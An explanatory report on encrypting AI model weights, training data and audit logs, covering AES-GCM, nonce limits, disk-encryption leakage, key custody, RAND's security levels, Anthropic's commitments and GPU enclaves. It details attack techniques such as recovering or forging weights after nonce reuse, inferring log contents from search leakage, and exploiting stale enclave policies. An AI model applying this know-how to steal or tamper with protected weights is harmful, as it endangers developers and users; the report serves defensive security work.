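# Encrypting AI model weights, training data and audit logs: suitable schemes, what they leak, and how staff can still search the logs

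## What encryption hides, what it leaves visible, and from whom

Encryption converts readable data, called plaintext, into ciphertext, which nobody can turn back without a secret key. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) use it to protect three large stores of data. Model weights are the numbers a model acquires in training that determine its behaviour, so anyone who copies them has the model. The training corpus is the text, images and other data from which the model learned. Audit logs record what users, staff and models did, including the prompts received, answers sent and files opened. RAND, a US research organisation, listed 38 ways to steal weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), and attackers have already used the vast majority of them.

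How much encryption helps depends on what people need to do with the data. Encrypting a store well is fairly easy if staff only ever read it whole, but much harder if they have to search it, because finding a record reveals something about it to the server.

### How people use the three stores

A laboratory saves a model's weights when training ends and seldom changes them. The servers that run the model load the complete set, and nobody looks up individual weights. RAND observes that the weights of frontier models run to terabytes, which makes unauthorised copying easier to notice, and that most uses of a model do not require free read access to its weights. The weights are also a single identifiable object, which RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) contrasts with research know-how held in source code, messages and people's heads. A thief who obtains the weights needs little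 more than computing power and the model's architecture, which may be possible to infer from the structure of the weights.

Engineers read the training corpus in bulk. They remove duplicates, filter out unwanted material, delete items on request and read it all again for the next model. Much of a typical corpus comes from public pages or commercial suppliers, so a developer has less exclusive control over it than over the weights. The selection of material, along with any private data in it, is often the part that deserves secrecy.

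Unlike model weights and training data, audit logs are written continuously but read only occasionally, in ways that are hard to predict. Eight months after an event, an investigator may want every record that mentions a particular account, file or chemical, a search nobody anticipated when the logs were written.

An invented laboratory gives a sense of scale. Its model has 1 trillion parameters at 2 bytes each, so the weights occupy 2 terabytes (TB). Its training corpus occupies 60 TB. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, a thief could copy the weights in about 27 minutes and the corpus in a little over 13 hours. The laboratory's systems write 50 million log records a day, or nearly 580 a second on average. Each record has 10 searchable keywords, such as the account name, the model version and the tool that the model called, so an index from keywords to records would gain 500 million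 entries a day.

### Data at rest, in transit and in use

Data at rest lies on disks and in backups, data in transit crosses a network, and data in use sits in the memory of a machine that is computing on it. Ordinary encryption covers the first two states well, but a processor normally needs the plaintext, so a server that answers prompts has the decrypted weights in memory. Enclaves and homomorphic encryption can protect data in use. An enclave is a hardware-isolated part of a processor, or a whole virtual machine, whose memory the host cannot read in plaintext. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) calls this a trusted execution environment. Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on ciphertexts, so the server can compute on the data without decrypting it.

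A claim that encryption protects data in every state, whether stored, moving or in use, needs checking against the whole system. The database company MongoDB advertised Queryable Encryption, its product for searching encrypted fields, as keeping data "secure in-transit, at-rest, in memory, in logs, and in backups". In *Security Analysis of MongoDB Queryable Encryption*, Gui, Paterson and Tang (2023) found that the database's operating logs held enough statistical information about the queries and the data to recover many of the encrypted values.

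### Authenticated, randomised and deterministic encryption

*How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal standard for good encryption, under which an attacker who has realistic computing power and knows the length of a message cannot guess any function of its content noticeably better than at random. The attacker cannot tell, for example, which letter the message begins with or whether it contains a given word. Searching a log means finding out which records contain a given word, so a scheme that lets the server search without the key has to give up part of this guarantee.

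Authenticated encryption encrypts data under a secret key and also detects any change to the ciphertext. The usual example is AES-GCM, the Advanced Encryption Standard cipher in Galois/Counter Mode. It takes a key, a plaintext and a nonce, which is a number that must never repeat under the same key. It produces a ciphertext as long as the plaintext, plus a short tag. On decryption, the software recomputes the tag and rejects the data if it doesn't match. NIST, the US standards institute, stresses that the mode's security depends strongly on nonces not repeating. If a nonce repeats under the same key, anyone with both ciphertexts can work out how their plaintexts differ.

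NIST limits AES-GCM with random nonces to 2^32 encryptions per key, about 4.3 billion. At that limit, the chance that any two of the standard 96-bit nonces have matched is about 2^-33, or one in 8.6 billion. The invented laboratory, which encrypts each log record separately, would reach the limit after 86 days and would need a new key before then. Günther, Thomson and Wood (2026) explain in *Usage Limits on AEAD Algorithms* that such limits exist because overusing one key gives an attacker an advantage against both secrecy and tamper detection. NIST is revising the standard. Its *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) announced the removal of tags shorter than 96 bits and proposed a wider variant of the mode, with a suggested limit of 2^64 encryptions per key.

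AES-GCM with fresh nonces is randomised encryption, in which the same plaintext gives a different ciphertext each time. Deterministic encryption always gives the same ciphertext for the same plaintext under the same key. (In the encryption of memory and disks the address usually enters the calculation too, so the repetition shows only at the same address.) Suppose that two log records both carry the account name "m.ortega". Shortened, and with invented values, the stored fields might look like this:

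| Record | Plaintext | Randomised | Deterministic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | m.ortega | 8c41…e7 | a63d…50 |
| 2 | m.ortega | 1f09…b2 | a63d…50 |

Unlike the randomised column, the deterministic column lets anybody see that the two records belong together, though not whose they are. The repeated value also makes the records searchable. An investigator encrypts "m.ortega" and sends the result, a63d…50, to the server, where an ordinary database index finds both records. In *SoK*, a survey of protected database search, Fuller, Varia and colleagues (2017) identify this compatibility with ordinary indexes as the method's attraction. The drawback they identify is that the server can see which values are equal before anyone has run a search.

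With either kind of encryption, protecting the data depends on protecting the key. Large systems use envelope encryption, in which a data key encrypts the data and a master key, kept in a separate key service, encrypts the data key. To read the weights, a server fetches the encrypted data key, asks the key service to decrypt it, and then uses it to decrypt the 2 TB of weights. The laboratory can replace its master key by re-encrypting only the 32-byte data key. MongoDB's product has a similar arrangement, as Gui and colleagues describe it. The client's master key can be stored in a cloud key service, and the keys for searchable fields are stored encrypted on the database server. The client downloads and decrypts those keys when it connects and keeps them in memory until the connection ends, which makes the client worth attacking.

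### What still shows

In cryptography, leakage is the information that a scheme gives away by design. *Attack of the week* (2019), a blog post on searchable encryption, calls it a nearly unavoidable by-product of any encrypted database that answers queries. A security proof for such a database sets an upper bound on the leakage but does not show what an attacker can work out from it, which Fuller and colleagues acknowledge is often difficult to judge. They roughly rank the types of leakage from least to most damaging: sizes, record identifiers, which values are equal, and finally the order of values or part of the plaintext itself.

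Equality leakage is what an observer learns from seeing that two encrypted values are the same. If the laboratory encrypts account names deterministically and one ciphertext appears in 3 million of the day's 50 million records, the account probably belongs to an automated service, because no person could generate that many records in a day.

Length leakage comes from the sizes of ciphertexts or the number of results. Suppose each log record has an outcome field containing either "allowed" or "denied". AES-GCM preserves length, so an encrypted "allowed" is always one byte longer than an encrypted "denied". An observer can therefore read the whole column without breaking the encryption, even though it is randomised. Padding every value to the same size removes this difference.

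The access pattern is the set of encrypted records or memory locations that an operation touches. When an investigator searches for a keyword, the server sees which records it returns. If one search returns records 118, 2040 and 7731, and the next returns 2040 and 7731, the server learns that two records contain both keywords. *Peekaboo, I See Your Queries* (Nie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the access pattern of a series of queries as the list DB(q₁), DB(q₂) and so on, where DB(q) is the identifiers of the records that match query q. The access pattern therefore also reveals the number of results for each query, |DB(q)|.

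The search pattern shows which searches repeat earlier ones. In many schemes a keyword always produces the same search token, as *Revisiting the attacker's knowledge in inference attacks against Searchable Symmetric Encryption* (2025) assumes in its model of the attacker. An investigator who looks up the same employee every morning for two weeks sends the same token 14 times, and anyone watching the log server can tell that an inquiry is in progress. Using a new token for each search does not completely hide the repetition, because two searches that return nearly the same records were probably for the same keyword.

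### Who is looking

A snapshot attacker copies the stored data once, for example from a stolen backup. Randomised encryption protects well against this attacker if the keys are stored elsewhere and no plaintext copy is left within reach. RAND lists less secure extra copies among the routes of attack. Deterministic encryption protects less well because the stolen copy shows which encrypted values are equal.

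A copy of a live database also tends to contain more than its tables. In *Why Your Encrypted Database Is Not Secure*, Grubbs, Ristenpart and Shmatikov (2017) argue that theoretical work assumes a snapshot attacker never sees past queries, while any real snapshot includes traces of them. A 2017 blog summary of the paper sorts these traces by the kind of break-in: access to the disk exposes the database's logs, access to the query engine exposes diagnostic tables, and access to memory exposes caches. The attack on MongoDB by Gui and colleagues fits this argument, since it needed only one copy of what was on disk and a public dataset that resembled the original. An AI developer therefore has two logs to consider, the audit log and the operating log of the database that stores it, because the operating log can leak the audit log's contents.

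A persistent attacker watches the server over time and sees every search. Most research assumes this attacker is "honest-but-curious", meaning that the server follows the protocol correctly but analyses everything that passes through it. Purpose-built search indexes reveal little until somebody searches, so they protect far better against a snapshot than against a persistent attacker. Real intruders often watch in short spells, because continuous monitoring risks detection. Re-encrypting the database between two spells prevents an intruder from matching records directly, but Nie and colleagues still linked searches across the gap by relying on the fact that words that occur together before it mostly occur together after it.

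An injecting attacker can also cause chosen text to be stored. *All Your Queries Are Belong to Us* (Zhang, Katz and Papamanthou, 2016) describes attacks that use this ability. In the simplest, the attacker plants a record containing a single chosen word, and then knows that any search returning that record was a search for that word. Fuller and colleagues considered injection plausible for a database that takes in e-mail and harder for hospital records. Injection is comparatively easy against an AI service, because its logs consist largely of what customers type. A customer who has also compromised the log server can carry out the attack.

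Encryption alone does not protect against an insider who holds a key, because the key service decrypts for an authorised engineer whether the engineer is repairing a fault or working for a competitor. The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, and RAND's list of attacks includes bribery, extortion and placing a candidate on the staff. Encryption alone also does not stop an outsider with an engineer's stolen credentials, or a model that runs as an agent with an engineer's permissions. The laboratory has to rely on limits to what each key can decrypt in all three cases, and on a record of the key's use that the holder cannot alter.

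For the invented laboratory, the stores, their uses and the attackers to plan for look like this:

| Store | Usual operations | Likely attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (2 TB) | Written once per version; loaded whole by the servers that run the model | Snapshot attacker with a copy from storage; persistent attacker on a running server; insider with a key |
| Corpus (60 TB) | Read in bulk; deduplicated, filtered, partly deleted | Snapshot attacker with a stolen copy; injecting attacker who publishes pages for the crawler to collect; insider with a key |
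| Audit logs (50 million records a day) | Written constantly; searched by keyword at unpredictable times | Snapshot attacker with a backup; persistent attacker on the log server; injecting attacker among the customers; insider with search rights |

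## Encrypting stored weights and controlling the keys

Model weights are the easiest of the three stores to encrypt well. Nobody searches them, so the storage system does not need to compare or index encrypted values, and users lose no functionality under randomised authenticated encryption. A thief who copies the ciphertext learns little beyond the model's rough size. For example, 2 TB at 2 bytes per parameter suggests a trillion parameters. The difficult part is protecting the key, because every server that runs the model has to obtain it, and those 32 bytes are enough to decrypt the whole model.

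### From checkpoint to ciphertext

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights. The invented laboratory's 2 TB checkpoint is too large to encrypt as one AES-GCM message. AES-GCM numbers a message's 16-byte blocks with a 32-bit counter and reserves two of its values, so one message can hold at most 2^32 − 2 blocks, or about 68.7 GB. The specification is still Dworkin (2007), *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation*, because NIST had not yet drafted a revision when it called for comments in June 2026.

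Much smaller pieces work better in practice. Software should not use decrypted data until it has checked the tag, so with a 68 GB message a server would have to hold all 68 GB before it could trust the first byte. Pieces of 64 MiB (67,108,864 bytes) avoid this, and a server can decrypt many of them in parallel. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Software cuts the checkpoint into 64 MiB pieces. For 2 TB this gives 29,803 pieces, the last of them only partly full.
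2. It generates a random 256-bit data key for this version of the model.
3. It encrypts each piece with AES-GCM under the data key and a fresh 96-bit nonce. With each piece it supplies associated data, which GCM authenticates without encrypting: the model's name, the version, the number of the piece and the total number of pieces.
4. It sends the data key to the key service, which encrypts ("wraps") it under the master key and returns the result. The software stores the wrapped key next to the pieces and erases the unwrapped one.
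5. A server that needs the model fetches the pieces and the wrapped key and identifies itself to the key service. If the request satisfies the policy for that key, the service returns the data key. The server decrypts the pieces and rejects any whose tag does not match.

A nonce takes 12 bytes and a tag 16, so encryption adds 28 bytes to each piece, or about 0.83 MB to the 2 TB. With 4 KiB pieces, it would add 13.7 GB.

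Without the piece number in the associated data, an intruder who can write to storage could swap pieces 400 and 401 and every tag would still match, because each piece is a valid ciphertext on its own. Each version has its own data key, so a piece of version 6 would normally fail its check in version 7. Including the version in the associated data ensures that the check still fails if the software mistakenly encrypts both versions under one key. The associated data does not stop the intruder from replacing all of version 7, including its wrapped key, with version 6. To detect that, the server must learn which version to expect from somewhere other than the storage system.

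The master key belongs in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that encrypts and decrypts with a key but does not export it. *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, guidance from US and allied security agencies, recommends such a device for the keys that protect weights, outputs and logs. The policy attached to the master key states who may use it and under what conditions. For the laboratory's production model, the policy might allow only the accounts of the servers that run the model to use the key, only for version 7 and only from the production network.

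Rotation means replacing keys on a schedule or after an incident. Rotating the master key takes little work because only the wrapped data keys change. If a data key is stolen, the laboratory has to re-encrypt all 2 TB, which helps only if the thief has not yet copied the ciphertext.

### Nonces

Using a new data key for each version of the model is the better practice, because a stolen key then decrypts only that version, although one key could safely encrypt far more. The standard allows 2^32 encryptions per key with random nonces, enough for more than 144,000 versions of the laboratory's model. The volume of data is not a problem either. Within a message, GCM never repeats a block of its pseudorandom stream, whereas truly random data occasionally would. An observer's chance of exploiting such differences grows with the square of the number of blocks, and is about 2^-55 for the 1.25 × 10^11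 blocks in 2 TB.

The realistic danger is a programming error that reuses nonces. Suppose the software uses each piece's number as its nonce, which is safe as long as it encrypts each piece only once per key. A job writes 12,000 pieces, crashes, and restarts with the same data key from a slightly later state of the training run. It then encrypts 12,000 different pieces under nonces it has already used.

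GCM derives a stream of pseudorandom bytes S from the key and the nonce and combines it with the plaintext P by exclusive-or (⊕), which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree. With the same key and nonce, S is the same both times and cancels out:

C₁ ⊕ C₂ = (P₁ ⊕ S) ⊕ (P₂ ⊕ S) = P₁ ⊕ P₂

If a byte is 3C (in hexadecimal) in the earlier weights and 3D in the later ones, and the stream byte is A7 for both, the ciphertexts are 9B and 9A. They differ by 01, as the plaintexts do. Anyone who has the earlier weights, perhaps because they belong to a published base model, can use this difference to calculate the later ones.

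Reusing a nonce also defeats GCM's tamper detection. GCM computes a tag as T = G(H, A, C) ⊕ M, where A is the associated data, C is the ciphertext, H is a secret that depends only on the key, and M is a mask that depends on the key and the nonce. XORing two tags made with the same key and nonce cancels M and leaves a polynomial equation in which H is the only unknown. For 64 MiB pieces, the equation has a degree of about 4.2 million, and a computer can still solve it. If there are several solutions, the attacker can find the right one by testing forgeries. An attacker who knows H can alter any piece encrypted under that key and calculate a matching tag. Because flipping a ciphertext bit flips the same bit of the plaintext, an attacker who also knows the file's layout can change chosen weights, and the server will load them without an error.

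Longer nonces are less likely to repeat by chance. Preuß Mattsson finds in *Collision Attacks on Galois/Counter Mode (GCM)* that GCM with random nonces gives less than 128 bits of security, and that the recommended 96-bit length lowers the figure further. In a call for comments in January 2025, NIST cited two designs, XAES-256-GCM and DNDK-GCM, that derive a fresh key from the main key and a longer nonce. The wider mode that NIST has since proposed would use 192-bit nonces by default. The risk of repeated nonces matters more for log records than for weights, because the laboratory encrypts millions of log records every day.

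### Disk encryption and what two snapshots show

Many storage systems already encrypt whole disks, usually with AES-XTS, and a laboratory may rely on this alone. XTS encrypts each 16-byte block as C = E(P ⊕ T) ⊕ T, where E is AES under one key and T is a value the disk software calculates from the block's address using a second key. The ciphertext must fit in the same sector as the plaintext, which leaves no room for a nonce or an authentication tag.

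There is therefore no integrity check. If an intruder changes one bit of ciphertext, decryption turns the surrounding 16-byte block, which holds eight weights, into eight random numbers and reports no error. That would probably damage the model enough for somebody to notice. Copying an older ciphertext back to the same address is harder to detect, because it restores older, plausible weights.

XTS also produces the same ciphertext whenever the same data is written to the same address under the same key. Suppose the laboratory fine-tunes its model, training the finished model a little further. It freezes 90 of the 100 equally large layers and saves the result over the old file. Someone who obtains copies of the encrypted disk from before and after will find that 1.8 TB of the file is identical and 200 GB has changed. They can tell that the new version is a fine-tune, how much of the model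 the laboratory retrained and, from the position of the changes in the file, which layers.

The comparison also works inside the retrained layers, since a block's ciphertext stays the same only if all eight of its weights do. If light training changes a random 10% of a layer's weights, about 43% of its blocks (0.9^8) stay the same, so the observer can estimate how heavily the laboratory trained each layer. The observer can't recover the value of any weight this way, but could discover work for a customer or an unannounced repair to a safety feature.

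AES-GCM with fresh nonces prevents the comparison if the software rewrites the whole checkpoint. If the software saves time by rewriting only the pieces that changed, an observer can still identify those roughly 2,980 pieces, because randomised encryption does not hide the location of writes.

Disk encryption remains worth having for drives that leave the building. On a running server, however, the operating system decrypts the file for any program with permission to read it, an intruder's included. (Many processors use the same mode to encrypt memory.)

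### Who can use the master key

A hardware security module stops people from copying the master key, but it decrypts for anyone with permission, so control of the key depends largely on how many people must approve before the module decrypts.

Two-person approval prevents any employee from opening the weights alone. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes its own system in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). An employee who needs the weights has to authenticate with a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. RAND recommends that several people, including an executive such as the chief information security officer, approve each full copy of the weights, and that at least two people approve any change to sensitive code. It adds that nobody should be able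 to bypass the second approval, for example by opening files directly. The same applies to keys, so the key service should check both approvals itself. If a web portal collects the approvals and then calls the key service from its own account, anyone who takes over that account can use the keys without approval.

Threshold splitting divides a key into shares so that a set number of custodians can restore it, while any smaller number learn nothing about it. In the method that Adi Shamir published in 1979, the shares are points on a curve. Suppose the key is 42 and any two of three custodians should be able to recover it. The laboratory picks a random slope, 17, calculates 42 + 17x modulo 97 for x = 1, 2 and 3, and gives the custodians the results, 59, 76 and 93 respectively. Custodians 1 and 3 can together calculate the slope, (93 − 59) / 2 = 17, and then the key, 59 − 17 = 42. One custodian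 alone cannot rule out any key from 0 to 96, because each possible key has a line that passes through that custodian's point. A real key needs a far larger prime than 97, and a scheme that requires three shares uses a quadratic curve.

Splitting suits the backup of a master key because it guards against both a dishonest custodian and a careless one. If each custodian has an independent 10% chance of losing a share, the key becomes unrecoverable 0.9% of the time when any three of five shares are enough to rebuild it, and 41% of the time when all five are needed. The custodians should combine their shares only inside a hardware module, because an ordinary computer that reassembled the key would hold all of it.

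Separating duties is simpler. Storage administrators can copy the ciphertext but not decrypt it, while key administrators manage permissions but cannot access the storage. A key administrator could still get around this by granting decryption rights to an account that also reads the storage, so policy changes need a second approver too. The separation also doesn't stop engineers who install software on the servers that run the model. They need neither storage access nor decryption rights, because the server decrypts the weights for whatever program they install. RAND therefore counts code that can access the weights, and configuration files that affect security, as sensitive in the same way as the weights.

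The best general quantum attack on AES with 256-bit keys would still need about 2^128 steps, but a large quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve encryption, which laboratories may use to send a data key to another data centre or to a cloud partner. An attacker could record the wrapped key and the ciphertext today and decrypt both years later. ML-KEM, a US federal standard since 2024, avoids this. The sender uses the recipient's public key to generate a 32-byte secret and a ciphertext (1,568 bytes in the strongest version) from which only the recipient can recover that secret. The sender then uses the secret as an AES key to wrap the data key. Some designs add an elliptic-curve exchange as a precaution, so that an attacker has to break both. How urgent this is for weights depends on how long they stay worth stealing. A model that competitors overtake within two years may no longer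 be worth stealing by the time an attacker could decrypt it.

### RAND's levels and Anthropic's commitments

RAND's 2024 report defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers that each should be able to stop. Every level includes the measures of those below it. On encryption and keys they ask for the following:

| Level | Attackers | Encryption and keys |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | At least 128-bit encryption in storage and over untrusted networks |
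| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | At least 256-bit encryption in storage; all keys in a key management system; authentication before decryption |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Dedicated machines for weights and keys; approval of each full copy by several people |
| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups in their standard operations | An enclave generates the key and alone holds it; only audited, signed code decrypts |
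| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | No recovery route for any key |

Up to SL3, an authorised server receives the data key, so the laboratory has to trust the software on that server. At SL4, the key never leaves the enclave. The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about what the higher levels require. Some thought SL3 was enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some said weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable. RAND's figures for SL3 are 20 people who can make copies, 50 with direct access on an isolated network and 100 with access through an interface that limits output.

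Output limits matter because encryption no longer protects the weights once an authorised program holds the plaintext. One of RAND's options for SL3 is to cap what leaves the secure environment each year at, for example, 1% of the size of the weights, which is 20 GB for the invented laboratory. RAND also suggests a quota of 1 GB a month for each researcher and a maximum of perhaps 50 accounts. Fifty full quotas would total 600 GB a year, which is far above the 20 GB cap and enough to export a compressed copy of the model. A copy with 4 bits per weight, which RAND says can still perform decently, would take up only 500 GB. RAND advises a large safety margin for this reason, and a laboratory that adopts the quotas should calculate its own margin.

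Anthropic's commitments deal more with access than with cryptography. Its 2025 report lists encryption among its network security measures but does not state key lengths or where the company keeps its keys, so outsiders cannot compare it with RAND's table on those points. The two-person approval and the limits on outgoing traffic, which Anthropic calls preliminary, resemble SL3. However, Anthropic's standard covers a narrower range of attackers than SL3. It excludes "sophisticated" insiders, a category that includes anyone who has lasting access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process the weights. These employees are the people best placed to misuse a key. Two-person approval surely makes theft harder for them, but Anthropic does not claim to be protected against them.

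GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, reports in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic will continue to maintain at least this standard for models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, as updated in May 2026, Anthropic aims to complete a strong majority of a list of security improvements by July 2027. The published version omits details that might help attackers. In the roadmap, Anthropic also doubts that isolated networks are feasible within the next one to two years, whereas RAND's SL5 relies on them for nearly everything except serving the finished model.

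### How the protection fails

Encrypting the stored weights does not protect them if a readable copy exists elsewhere. Suppose the laboratory runs 300 instances of its model, and each saves the decrypted weights to a local disk so that it can restart quickly. This creates 300 readable copies. Saving the encrypted weights instead would add only a short delay to each restart. If a processor core decrypts 4 GB per second, 32 cores need about 16 seconds to decrypt 2 TB.

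Training machines are easier to overlook. A mid-training checkpoint often stores each weight at 32 bits together with two running averages, which takes 12 bytes per parameter, so the laboratory's would occupy 12 TB. Late in training, such a file is worth nearly as much as the finished model, yet a team may encrypt only the version it releases. RAND expects researchers to copy weights to other servers for their own work, and at SL2 it asks the organisation either to block such copies or to search for them regularly. SL3 forbids even authorised users from reading the weights directly, and RAND concedes that popular software for debugging and studying a model's internal workings does not comply.

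Service accounts, the identities under which programs run, are another weak point. A server that restarts overnight cannot wait for two people, so its account must be able to decrypt unattended. If the laboratory gives one account the right to use every key, a flaw in a minor evaluation tool that shares the account exposes every model. Credentials for these accounts also leak. RAND cites a count in which 5.5 of every 1,000 code submissions on GitHub contained unprotected secrets such as passwords and access keys, and a search that found dozens of administrator keys for Amazon's cloud in public software packages. Using a separate key for each version and environment limits the damage. The key service's log can also help staff notice misuse, because 300 instances that restart once a day make only about 300 requests, and a request from an unfamiliar machine stands out. However, a thief needs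 only one request to obtain the data key and could copy the ciphertext in less than half an hour at 10 gigabits per second, so the laboratory would have to react within that time.

A laboratory that loses the key to its encrypted weights loses the weights too, which is also why it can delete data by destroying the key. This can happen when a hardware module fails, someone deletes a key by mistake or too many custodians leave. Such an accident can waste a very large sum, since RAND reports estimated training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND nevertheless rules out any alternative access or retrieval system at SL5, which would seem to exclude a split backup of the key, and accepts that losing the key means losing the data permanently. Below SL5, most laboratories will want a backup key. They should test it by using it to restore a full checkpoint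 before they destroy an old key.

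## Keeping weights secret while the model runs

Encryption in storage no longer protects the weights once the model starts, because on an ordinary machine anyone who controls the operating system can copy the decrypted weights from memory. An enclave prevents them from reading that memory. Attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which code it is running, lets the key service withhold the data key from any program the laboratory has not approved. This also prevents engineers who install software on the servers from using an unapproved program to get the key, which key permissions alone do not prevent.

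Both protections depend on the processor's signing keys staying secret. Researchers have extracted such keys from Intel and AMD server processors, in one case with equipment that cost less than $1,000.

### From encrypted file to running model

On servers, the enclave is usually a confidential virtual machine. Intel's version is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory so that the hypervisor, the host software that starts and stops virtual machines, cannot read it. Large models do most of their computing on graphics processors (GPUs), and NVIDIA extended the protection to these with its Hopper generation. Red Hat (2026) also describes support on the later Blackwell and Rubin generations.

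NVIDIA publishes only an outline of its design. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the details for the H100, a Hopper GPU, by intercepting the traffic between its parts. They stress that the GPU's protection works only together with a confidential virtual machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) gives a reference design for releasing the key. Combined, the two accounts give this sequence:

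1. The virtual machine boots. At each stage, the platform records a cryptographic hash of the code it is about to run, from the firmware to the program that loads the model. Changing one byte of that code changes the hash. The loader itself contains no secrets, because the host can read its file.
2. The GPU boots and accepts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The driver in the virtual machine and a small processor on the GPU agree on a master secret, from which they derive 44 keys for different channels and directions.
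3. The GPU attests. It signs a report with a key derived from a secret fused into the chip and from measurements of its firmware. Software in the virtual machine checks a chain of five certificates, asks NVIDIA whether any has been revoked, and compares the measurements with NVIDIA's reference values. It uses its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, so a compromised driver cannot supply a false one.
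4. The virtual machine attests. It creates a temporary key pair and includes the public key in a document that the hardware signs. The key service checks the signature and the hashes, unwraps the data key, encrypts it to that public key and sends it back. The host relays the message but cannot read it.
5. The loader fetches the 29,803 encrypted pieces of the checkpoint, decrypts them inside the virtual machine and checks each tag.
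6. The driver encrypts the weights again, under a key shared with the GPU, and places them in a staging buffer in ordinary memory. The GPU copies them in, checks them and decrypts them into a protected region of its own memory.

In this arrangement the key service may never receive the GPU's report. It relies on the approved software in the virtual machine to check the GPU, and it can identify that software only by the processor's signature. If an attacker can forge that signature, the GPU check gives no protection either.

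The weights are not encrypted everywhere along this path:

| Location | Encrypted? | Further protection |
|---|---|---|
| Main memory of the virtual machine | Yes, deterministically | The processor restricts access by the host |
| Staging buffer | Yes, with a new initialisation vector for each transfer | Tags reveal changes |
| GPU memory | No | A firewall blocks the host; the memory sits inside the GPU's package |
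| Links between Hopper GPUs in "Protected PCIe" mode | No | Physical security of the server |

Gu and colleagues tested the GPU's firewall by reading its entire 16 MB register space from the host. With protection on, 99.78% of the fields returned zero, but 1,042 still returned other values, not all of which NVIDIA has publicly explained. They also found that commands between the processor and the GPU have encrypted contents but largely readable metadata, and that the timing of large transfers gives clues to their size. These leaks reveal the machine's activity but not the weights. The team could not assess the path used by CUDA, NVIDIA's main computing software, because that code is closed.

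Their tests used one GPU, whereas the invented laboratory's weights would fill at least 25 H100s with 80 GB each, so the links between GPUs also matter. A reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirms that a physical attack could expose data on these links, but adds that an analyser for NVIDIA's proprietary protocol may be hard to obtain. An assessor should treat this difficulty as an obstacle to the attacker, not as encryption.

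### What the protection costs

Most of the slowdown comes from moving data between the processor and the GPU. Once the weights are loaded, that traffic is small. A 4,000-token prompt, at 4 bytes per token ID, is 16 kilobytes. The GPU computes on plaintext at its usual speed. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports a 4–8% loss of throughput on the H100, which shrank as the GPU processed longer inputs and more requests at once.

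Loading the weights adds a second round of encryption, which would take about as long as decrypting the stored pieces. The added delay would be negligible on a server that restarts once a day, but not on one that swaps models every few minutes.

Results for newer hardware depend on the configuration. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) covers seven production models on a single machine with eight B200 GPUs and Intel TDX, and includes the loss of bandwidth between the GPUs. It does not time attestation or virtual machine startup, or measure transfers between machines, which it describes as structurally harder to protect. The laboratory would need the figure for transfers between machines, because its model takes up 2 TB and eight B200s have about 1.4 TB of memory between them. The model would fit on one machine if the laboratory stored each weight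 in 1 byte. The benchmark also assumes that the security guarantee holds, so a low overhead is not evidence that the enclave withstands attack.

### Systemic and introduced risks

Pattern Labs, a company that assesses the security of AI systems, and Anthropic assume an attacker who controls everything outside the enclave, including the host, the network and the storage that holds the encrypted weights. The model owner, the owner of the prompts and the cloud provider each treat the other two as possible attackers. Their paper covers only running finished models, and it gives an insecure backup of the weights as an example of what it leaves out.

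It divides the remaining risks into systemic and introduced risks. Systemic risks come with the components: a flaw in the processor's isolation, a stolen hardware signing key, or malicious code planted at a supplier. A laboratory cannot redesign the processor, but it can install patches quickly and, for the models that most need protection, employ experts to look for unknown flaws. Introduced risks are mistakes in building or configuring the system, and the laboratory can remove them.

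The policy for releasing the key is a fruitful place to look for introduced risks, because anyone who can edit it alone can have the key sent to an ordinary machine and never touch the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the key service:

- The cloud provider's own key service is the most convenient and may support attestation already, but the provider, or anyone who compromises the laboratory's cloud account, could get round the policy.
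- A service on the laboratory's own machine removes the provider's control. The laboratory then has to protect the keys itself and write code that validates attestation documents, where a mistake could let a false enclave through.
- A service inside the enclave keeps the key within the protected boundary for its whole life, as RAND requires at SL4 and SL5. Some enclaves have no permanent storage, though, so the service may have to run continuously and hold its keys in encrypted memory.

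With the third arrangement, a power cut could destroy the only copy of the key, so the laboratory needs several enclaves that can pass it to each other after attestation.

A key policy that still accepts old software can expose the data key. Suppose version 11 of the loader had a bug that let a malformed file run an attacker's code. The laboratory fixes the bug in version 12 but forgets to remove version 11 from the key policy. An intruder on the host can then start version 11, wait for it to pass attestation and receive the data key, and exploit the old bug. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "bring your own vulnerable enclave". Enclaves in debug mode are similarly dangerous because the host can inspect them while they run.

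The hash in an attestation document also has to correspond to code that somebody has reviewed. If only one party compiles the loader, the others cannot tell whether the program matches the published source. A reproducible build solves this because anyone who compiles the same source gets the same hash. The firmware beneath the loader may not be reproducible, however. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by a participant in the effort, reports that a request for reproducible firmware at Google's cloud failed because Google builds its version with proprietary tools.

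### What repeated values in encrypted memory give away

A processor must read and rewrite any block of memory quickly and in any order, and storing a nonce and a tag for every block would take extra space and time. Server processors therefore encrypt memory with the same kind of deterministic method as disk encryption, so an observer can again see when a value repeats at the same address.

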